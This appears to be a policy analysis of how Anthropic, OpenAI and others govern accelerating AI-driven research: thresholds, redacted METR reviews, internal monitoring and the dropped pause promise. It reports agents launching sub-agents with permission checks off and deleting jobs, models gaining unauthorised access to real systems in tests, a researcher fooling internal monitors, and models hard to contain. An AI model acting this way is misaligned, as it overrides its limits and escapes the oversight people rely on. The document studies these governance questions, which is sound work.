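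METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about the company's data. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both of METR's November publications. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. In its assessment of the acceleration, METR explains that some of the redactions were difficult to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to keep secret.

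These terms were still better than those for an earlier review. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August document. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen much less than METR did in November. METR's evidence was also far better, though the public could see only a small part of it.

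Public models may not be enough for outsiders to check the doubling, because the most informative models may never be released. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, and outsiders cannot reconstruct those dates from product launches. Without the internal models, the scores fit a one-time jump about as well as a lasting acceleration.

Publication also takes time. METR's judgement about Anthropic's position on 15 July appeared 113 days later. If the pace had doubled by 15 July, Anthropic would have made about seven and a half months' worth of progress at the old rate before the judgement was public. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between the date a Risk Report covers and its publication, and the rest of the delay came from the outside review. Annual or half-yearly reviews are a poor way to detect an acceleration in time to respond, though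 they might be adequate for a slow-moving industry.

### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is valid apart from Anthropic's commercial interest, because if METR had described a method that made training much more efficient, other labs could have copied it, and the assessment would have added to the acceleration it was meant to measure. McCandlish conceded that the redactions kept outsiders from easily verifying METR's work, but he defended them because the material had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

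METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them. He also wants the US Congress to see the full version, and supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, giving it a week to hand over METR's full safety report or explain each redaction.

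Anthropic declined to provide the unredacted assessment or the omitted information. In her letter of 4 December, White gave the same general reason for the redactions that METR had reported, but did not explain each redaction. She accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with his committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

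Byrne answers Anthropic's stated objection, since a document that stays confidential does not help competitors. METR's staff had already seen the information on similar terms. A committee may be more likely to leak than a small team of evaluators, and its members would need technical advice to interpret what they read. But these are reasons to restrict who can read the document and how, and White raised neither.

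### What a formal crossing would change

If Anthropic determined that it had crossed the threshold, its models would become "highly capable" under the policy. Any Risk Report that covered them and had significant redactions would need a full external review. The reviewer would see the whole document except what Anthropic had to withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic would ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the reviewer, who could have no financial interest in the company.

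The reviewer would also have to publicly assess the redactions, including whether they were reasonably balanced against society's interest in transparency and whether they affected any disagreement with Anthropic. The reviewer could publish any criticism that didn't reveal confidential information, which includes intellectual property and proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost and size. Outsiders would therefore get a fuller judgement of the redactions but might still not see the redacted evidence.

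Anthropic can arrange such a review without crossing the threshold, as it partly did with METR. The trust can also demand one, but had not done so for the August Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. If Anthropic formally crossed the threshold, the review would become mandatory and would have to cover every section of the report.

Crossing the threshold would also make Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay development relevant, but probably neither would apply. One depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which is difficult to establish given OpenAI's recent progress. The other depends on strong evidence about every competitor's precautions. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met.

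Anthropic could announce that it had crossed the threshold and still be free to train and release its next model. It would have security, logging and alignment work to complete, some of which is already under way, but the policy does not require it to finish that work first. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where it has not promised to delay.

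## Have the evaluations changed what labs release or use internally?

By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly said that it withheld a model solely because of its research abilities. Their main restrictions that year were responses to hacking ability and other misuse. Results on automated research had smaller effects. They led Anthropic to study its models' potential for sabotage more closely, and OpenAI gave one model a higher rating for self-improvement. OpenAI still released that model, and Anthropic's staff heavily used a model that the company never released to the public.

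### How a test result reaches a decision

At Anthropic, employees handle every step from the test result to the decision. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, in-house specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards.

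The Risk Report has to explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, so the two executives can still go ahead after a worrying evaluation result, even if they accept that a risk has grown.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any it has analysed. Staff could use a model for some time before Anthropic makes that determination and the 30 days begin. If Anthropic thinks the model is only slightly riskier than its predecessors, it doesn't have to publish anything. However, several small increases in risk would eventually add up to a significant one, because the comparison is with models the company has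 already analysed.

Anthropic must include in its disclosures any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This rule ties disclosure to how the company uses a model, but it leaves out research that people still direct, which seems to account for most of the acceleration so far.

Outside reviews mostly come too late to affect the decisions they examine. METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of the February Risk Report on 8 May, and its reviews of the August edition in October and November. Such reviews can improve the next assessment, but by the time they appear, staff and customers have been using the models for months. Testing before release can have more influence. METR did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its publications.

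### The review before internal use

For automated research, the important decision is whether to let staff use a model. Anthropic reviews each model first, but the review is short. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, it also relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints, versions of the model saved earlier in training.

An older checkpoint may be less capable than the finished model, so a lab that tests only the checkpoint could miss a dangerous capability. Suppose the lab sets a cut-off of 0.6 on a research test and the checkpoint scores 0.55. The lab could conclude that the capability is absent, while a few more weeks of training raise the model's score to 0.65. A lab could allow for this by requiring a wider margin below the cut-off, but Anthropic has little room to do so because its best task-based tests no longer register improvements.

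Mowshowitz dislikes the reliance on old checkpoints but doubts that Anthropic could avoid it cheaply. He expects labs will increasingly have to accept the expense. A limited trial, such as the one Anthropic gave Model 2, provides some evidence about the finished model, but staff are using the model while the company is still finding out how risky it is.

Once a model is in general use at Anthropic, safety depends heavily on monitoring, and the coverage is uneven. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor checks all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another, which also sees the prompts, checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools.

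Anthropic was not logging one employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

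Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors by acting as a misbehaving model. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had had access to the notes and brainstorming behind the attacks, as they do to a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This conclusion is reassuring only as long as models have to write out their plans to carry them out.

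### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest case of a capability result changing a release. Because of a sharp increase in hacking ability, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in securing important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first language model that could automatically find many severe software vulnerabilities.

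In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has more extensive classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 without those filters remained available by invitation only. So the test result led Anthropic to delay general release and add safeguards, much as an if-then commitment is supposed to work.

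But Anthropic's policy contains no such commitment for hacking. According to the blog post on the August Risk Report, offensive hacking is not one of the policy's four threats and has no threshold, yet it led to more of the changes in the document than anything else. Anthropic restricted a model because of the hacking risk, but its threshold for automated research, which it had rewritten repeatedly, had not held back any model.

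Research ability does not seem to have influenced Anthropic's decision about releasing Mythos Preview. In its risk assessment, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, and neither judgement was a reason to hold the model back.

The restriction also did not affect research at Anthropic. Staff were using Mythos Preview by March, when the median respondent to the company's survey reported a fourfold productivity gain. The classifiers in Fable 5 similarly limit customers' use of the model but do not slow Anthropic's own researchers.

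### Model 2

Anthropic gave a routine explanation for not releasing Model 2. It told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions of its models that it trains and tests with no intention of releasing. The August Risk Report also mentions Model 1, which is similar in ability to the Mythos models and which Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely, even internally.

Other explanations are only inferences. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, says that Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic did raise its rating of misalignment risk in that report, but did not give this as its reason for keeping the model private. Mowshowitz guesses that Model 2 may be highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or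 likely to help other developers move faster.

"Exploratory" is an odd word for a model that Anthropic relies on so much. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate AI training data and automate other engineering tasks. The official explanation may still be true, because an experiment can turn out to be useful. Mowshowitz's first guess is compatible with that explanation, since Model 2 improved much more on Anthropic's test of research problems than on its general capability index.

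None of these accounts involves a failed test of research automation. Anthropic judged that Model 2 did not meet the threshold, though with less confidence than before. If the model's research ability affected the decision at all, it may have been a reason to keep the model private, because Anthropic could then benefit from it without giving competitors the same help.

### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is broader than the restriction of Mythos Preview because it applies to a whole class of future models. Ending it depends on preventing misuse by customers, so the pause could end without any change in how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In the same announcement, Amodei addressed the pace of research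 separately, by delaying the company's next large training run and requiring a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

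The employees' doubts are a stronger reason for caution than a gap in the misuse filters would be, because a model that is hard to control is dangerous even if only the company uses it. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is consistent with its policy, which treats models that help build their successors as one of the main sources of risk from misalignment.

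The report is about control, so it does not show that tests of research automation had alarmed the staff. But the two problems are connected, because a badly controlled model has more opportunities to interfere with the next model when a lab's models do more of its research.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI has also slowed a release over concerns about a model's hacking ability. In August, Axios reported that the company was delaying Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and in September OpenAI confirmed that it had.

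OpenAI's ratings for self-improvement have had much less effect. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally deployed model to reach High, and there was no public sign that the rating delayed its release.

There was no reason to expect a delay, because OpenAI's 2025 framework requires only stronger security for a model rated High in self-improvement. This makes some sense, since the danger comes mainly from OpenAI using the model internally or from a thief using it for the same purpose. But the framework does not require OpenAI to limit its own use of such a model for research.

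The rating probably also confirmed what OpenAI already knew, since the company had announced its "automated research intern" two months earlier. OpenAI's evidence on self-improvement has come largely from its own tests.

### Google DeepMind and reviews of internal use

As written, Google DeepMind's framework comes closer to governing internal use, because a high enough result on AI research evaluations triggers a safety review of large-scale use inside Google. But the framework leaves the company's own governance bodies to decide whether that review can lead to limits on what the model does for Google's researchers.

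Outside evaluators have begun to examine internal use. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside those companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Such a review doesn't depend on a release date, so it can cover models that are never released. It covers misalignment, though, not the risk that an obedient model speeds up research faster than anyone can oversee the work.

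### What research results have changed

Anthropic's sabotage reports are the best example of a research-automation threshold leading to action. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), the company practiced making the kind of argument it expected to need once a model crossed its threshold. It had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold, so its policy did not yet depend on the argument. METR reviewed the pilot to test how outside review would work.

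By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it knew that future models would be close to the threshold. SOFX quotes the company as saying that it "therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for future frontier models". In February 2026, Anthropic published a 53-page report on whether Opus 4.6 could undermine safety research, insert hidden weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of later models.

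The approaching threshold therefore changed what Anthropic had to argue, and the argument supported going ahead.

The threshold has also helped set the timetable for safety work. One goal tied to it was for Anthropic to match or beat its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It used an automated system and compared the findings with those of bug bounties run between April and September. The work concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, so it protects against misuse of a powerful model but does little about the speed of research.

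Incidents have prompted faster changes than test scores have. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that models had acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Those runs included 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access.

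Anthropic responded by raising its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes changes Anthropic had made over the previous month. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

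Labs can act on an incident more easily than on a capability score because they can see what went wrong and often what to fix. When a research score rises, staff have to agree on what it means for the pace of progress, and then on whether that pace is dangerous, before they can agree on what to do.

### Why withholding a model does not slow research

Withholding a model from release is the wrong way to control the risks of automated AI research, because a lab's researchers can still use the private model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next one. So even if no release has been blocked, that does not by itself show that labs ignore the results of AI research evaluations.

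Keeping a model private could speed up or slow down the lab's research. A lab short of computing power could run research agents or experiments on the chips it would otherwise use to answer customers' requests. But it would lose the revenue from those customers, which might leave it able to buy fewer chips later.

Withholding a model slows down other developers because they cannot use it in their own research or train their models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. To make distillation from Fable 5 less effective, Anthropic shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Fable 5 writes between actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, they gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking.

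A lab that withholds its best model therefore slows its rivals while its own research continues at full speed. An AI analyst quoted by Axios in August said Anthropic would probably be the first to reach human-level general AI if other companies were holding back and it did not pause internally.

To reduce acceleration, a lab has to restrict its own use of the model. It could limit which teams have access, bar the model from capabilities research, or cap the computing power available to its agents. Anthropic came closest with Model 2's limited trial and the 14-day wait it announced in November. The trial was a safety precaution, and staff later used the model heavily. The wait applies directly to capabilities research, but Anthropic introduced it as an experiment for every new frontier model, regardless of its evaluation scores.

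## Can a threshold set in advance bind a lab?

A threshold written in advance can delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Making a lab slow its own research is much harder. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with public goals that it can revise, after concluding that it might soon reach thresholds whose requirements it could not meet alone.

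### The case for deciding in advance

Under an if-then commitment, a lab must have certain safeguards ready if a model has a certain capability, and must delay deployment or development until those safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, made the case for these commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

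His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, might be that the model gives a better than 10% chance of success to someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The lab could then deploy the model only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. A lab that could not meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

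People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect danger soon expect the rule to require safeguards soon, while sceptics expect it to require little more than testing. Test designers also get a definite question to answer, and managers know which safeguards they need to build and by when. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, an early forum post supporting the idea, adds that published commitments help outsiders predict what labs will do.

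Deciding beforehand also guards against the rationalisations that Mowshowitz, on thezvi, expects from labs rushing to release models.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the approach, also presented company policies as practice for regulation. Labs would find out which tests and safeguards worked, and governments could build on the results. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that policymakers might be able to write such regulation in about two years.

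METR warned that automated AI research might require much more than ordinary safeguards, possibly including major advances in the science of AI safety and security. Those advances might take a long and unpredictable time, so a lab might commit to pausing indefinitely until they are made. Neither METR nor Paul Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking behind METR's proposal, expected voluntary promises to contain the risk by themselves. Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could dramatically reduce risk by creating urgency and making a pause more likely, but were no substitute for regulation.

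Part of this plan worked. By March 2026, GovAI had counted 11 other companies with similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. Inside Anthropic, the policy pushed many teams to work together on blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes that without the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A commenter on his post disputes how much this achieved, estimating that someone can still defeat any model's safeguards with about ten hours of effort.

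Regulation has not gone as far as its supporters hoped. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

### The promise to pause and its replacement

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explained how a pause would work if a model needed stronger protection than Anthropic could immediately provide. Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it had adequate security.

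A footnote qualified all this by letting Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise to pause but kept the safeguards already in place. Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would struggle to meet the requirements at higher levels. On the last point, RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic decided against defining the higher requirements loosely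 enough to be sure of meeting them, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

If Anthropic had declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, at great cost. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he expects a lab to assess risk more honestly if its findings do not trigger such severe consequences.

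The evidence since then is mixed. In August 2026, Anthropic rated misalignment risk higher than its formal arguments seemed to require, but it also omitted from its public Risk Report a sentence saying that its acceleration could plausibly exceed a factor of two. Milder consequences may have made the company more candid, but it still had some reason to play down results.

GovAI at first reacted badly to the new policy but later viewed it more positively, reasoning that an honest account of a company's limits is better than a promise the company will not keep. It had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It still sees a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and justifies deployment anyway will attract much less attention.

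Others regard the change as a broken promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. The commenter had also told staff that they could not achieve security against state-backed hackers and would end up changing the requirement. This suggests that even a strictly worded commitment does little to bind a lab if outsiders can see that the lab can't keep it.

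### When a model gets close, the line blurs

The original plan assumed that tests would show when a model had crossed a threshold, but Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk were inconclusive. Once its models passed most of the quick tests, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, although the results did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

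Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against these weapons in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that labs would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

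In October 2024, Anthropic had already stopped specifying evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed often and older ones could miss new dangers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still does not specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

An alternative to a numerical threshold is to require the developer to make a case, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this approach for the whole industry. Karnofsky compares it to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The authorities would specify which topics the case must address, and the developer would choose how to make it. Such a case can draw on every kind of evidence and does not become useless when one test saturates.

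But a developer can produce a persuasive document more easily than a safe model. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. METR, for example, criticized the evidence in the February 2026 Risk Report. This approach also still needs some kind of threshold, because someone has to decide when a developer must make its case. It mainly changes what the developer has to do after reaching that threshold.

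### The lab writes and revises its own rule

Anthropic has eased its requirements several times for reasons it judged sufficient. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on the internet. In October 2024, it decided that the level of ability it had specified did not justify those safeguards, and that reaching that level would instead trigger further testing. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below.

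In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights, and put the standard into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help through a widely shared jailbreak than by stealing a model. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company had learned something about the threat or had found the original standard too difficult to meet.

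The lab also interprets the rule. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would settle any unintended ambiguity, and the company would aim to clarify the wording in the next update.

Mowshowitz says he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a lab to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He nonetheless argues that labs should honour their thresholds even when a particular crossing seems not to count, and accept some real disadvantages in doing so. He thinks a lab should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it than at other times.

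Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. He notes that revision is not easy, since he began pushing for version 3.0 a year before its release. His approach makes sense when no decision depends on the change. Mowshowitz's approach is safer when a model is close to a threshold, because that is when a lab has most to gain from finding fault with its own rule. A lab could combine the two approaches by applying looser rules only to models whose training had not yet begun.

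*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes the stricter remedy of having labs act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. In 2020, for example, people might have called for a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers, which models have since done or nearly done. The exercise shows how far standards can drift, but it is less useful as a rule because nobody can establish what a lab would have promised, and some early fears turn out to be exaggerated.

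A more direct answer is to have outsiders decide. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. But its own policy leaves these decisions to its executives. Roughly once a year, an outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

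The rule on external review of Risk Reports is also circular, because a review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic decides a model is over the automated research threshold. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review earlier, which reduces the problem.

Karnofsky attributes the late requirement to a shortage of suitable reviewers. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the work. A reviewer could also make an unfair criticism that the company could not rebut without revealing secrets. Anthropic hopes the future requirement will encourage it and potential reviewers to gain experience now. GovAI thinks Anthropic could do more to help create qualified review organisations, and suggests requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability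 level. The board could take on this role immediately, though it would be less independent than an outside body.

### Who has to prove what

Progress speeds up gradually and labs can measure it only roughly, so "double the rate" can mean very different things depending on who has to prove what. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every estimate of acceleration is as uncertain as METR's October figure for Anthropic, whose 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, with equal uncertainty on both sides on a logarithmic scale. Three versions of the rule would then take effect at these points:

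| When the lab must act | Lowest estimate that requires action |
|---|---|
| Unless it is 95% confident that the pace is less than double | about 1.54 |
| If the pace is more likely than not at least double | 2.0 |
| Only if it is 95% confident that the pace is at least double | about 2.6 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 would require action only under the first version. If estimates rose by 0.1 a month, the first version would take effect more than ten months before the last. In that time, a lab could train and start using several new models.

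Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on the company. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out a danger but had no clear sign of it, and accepted that it would need stronger safeguards throughout. The drawback of this approach is false alarms, which METR warned about from the start. If a lab keeps taking expensive precautions against dangers that do not appear, its staff and the public may stop taking the warnings seriously.

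Two participants in a forum discussion of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* disagreed about how strict a standard should be. One argued that it could misclassify some systems as long as it identified more than 90% of the unsafe ones. The other thought 90% was too low, but observed that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause.

The right burden of proof depends on what the lab would have to do. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, it is worth taking when the harm's probability exceeds C/H. That threshold is 5% for a precaution that costs a twentieth as much as the harm it prevents, and 50% for one that costs half as much. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these costs, but the formula shows why the same evidence can justify better logging and outside review without justifying a halt.

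This is a strong argument against relying on a single threshold. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause lasting years once the company failed to rule out a capability. A policy with several steps could require light precautions on weak evidence and reserve a pause for stronger evidence. Each finding would burden the lab less, which would reduce the pressure that Karnofsky described.

### Stopping alone

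The main argument for abandoning the pause was that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that if careful companies stopped and others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful companies would become less able to do safety research at the frontier.

Karnofsky thinks some competitors not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He expects that a pause without clear evidence of danger would look alarmist and make later warnings less credible. He can imagine circumstances in which a company should pause alone, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to justify a binding promise.

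METR originally proposed an escape clause that would let a lab continue if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. The lab would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The clause was meant to make breaking the promise embarrassing and to alert governments. Karnofsky now expects that the admission would alarm nobody because the evidence would be too ambiguous. He also expects that other companies would learn they could drop their commitments whenever it was convenient.

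GovAI largely accepts the argument about rivals, but thinks that if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it was doing in early 2026. GovAI also thinks the company could have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum levels of staffing or spending for its safety goals. These would not require it to give up its competitive position.

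Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. GovAI observes that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, because it can now proceed without meeting the stronger requirements that the old policy would have kept in force.

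Anthropic's duty to delay when it is clearly in the lead answers part of the objection, since a leader can slow down for a while without being overtaken. But the duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes its lead is significant. Suppose it is nine months ahead and considers a three-month lead insignificant. If it stopped completely while its rivals kept their pace, the duty would expire after six months, whether or not Anthropic had made its models safe.

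The duty may never take effect, because competitors can keep their best models private. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, so it has little incentive to investigate that closely.

Anthropic has promised to be at least as careful as its rivals if all of them can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. This could work if every lab would rather be careful as long as the others were. Each could publish evidence of its safeguards, and none would have a good excuse for weaker ones. The promise would fail if even one lab preferred to race whatever the others did, because that lab's weak safeguards would release Anthropic from the obligation. Karnofsky believes that some companies do prefer to race regardless, and describes the commitments mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

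He decided against a stricter version, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking precautions. He argues that labs know too little about one another, and that the rule could force a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to a short pause that gave labs time to share evidence in confidence.

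Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that introduces a much better safeguard, if adopting it would cost Anthropic about the same as it cost the competitor, or less. It does not have to delay a model to do so. This commitment is the most modest but probably the easiest to apply, because it requires evidence about one safeguard at one company. Holding back every lab at once would require industry-wide limits.

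### A trigger that comes too late

A lab that waits for progress to double before it starts preparing may have no time left. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to secure its models against state-backed attackers within two years, except by pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Suppose such security takes two years to build and a lab starts on the day its pace of progress doubles. By the time the lab finishes, its models will have made four years' worth of progress at the old rate. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, effective compute would have grown about 6,600-fold, compared with 81-fold over two years at the old rate. If the lab detects the doubling late and so starts late, its models will have advanced even further by the time the security is ready.

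The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, so that a lab acts when tests suggest that a capability is near rather than waiting until it is clearly present. Labs have to choose the buffer's unit carefully, because a buffer measured in effective compute gives them less time when progress speeds up. Version 2.2 called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had quadrupled, or after six months of other improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would quadruple in about 3.8 months, but building a secure data centre would take just as long. A lab should therefore start preparing when it forecasts reaching a threshold within the time it needs to prepare, plus a margin for error.

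Earlier triggers would also help. Anthropic had two in 2025, which Version 3.0 dropped. The first was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. The second was the ability to do two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and Anthropic aimed to be close to meeting its next security standard by the time a model reached that point.

Anthropic could now base such a trigger on the share of its research that Claude leads, which reached about 26% in August, or on a lower rate of acceleration, such as 1.5. These figures are easier to obtain than a judgment about recursive self-improvement, but a lab could distort the share by changing how it counts or assigns tasks. Early triggers would sometimes go off when the danger was still small, so they are best suited to precautions that cost little or take a long time to prepare, such as more frequent measurement, access for outside evaluators and the first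 stages of security work.

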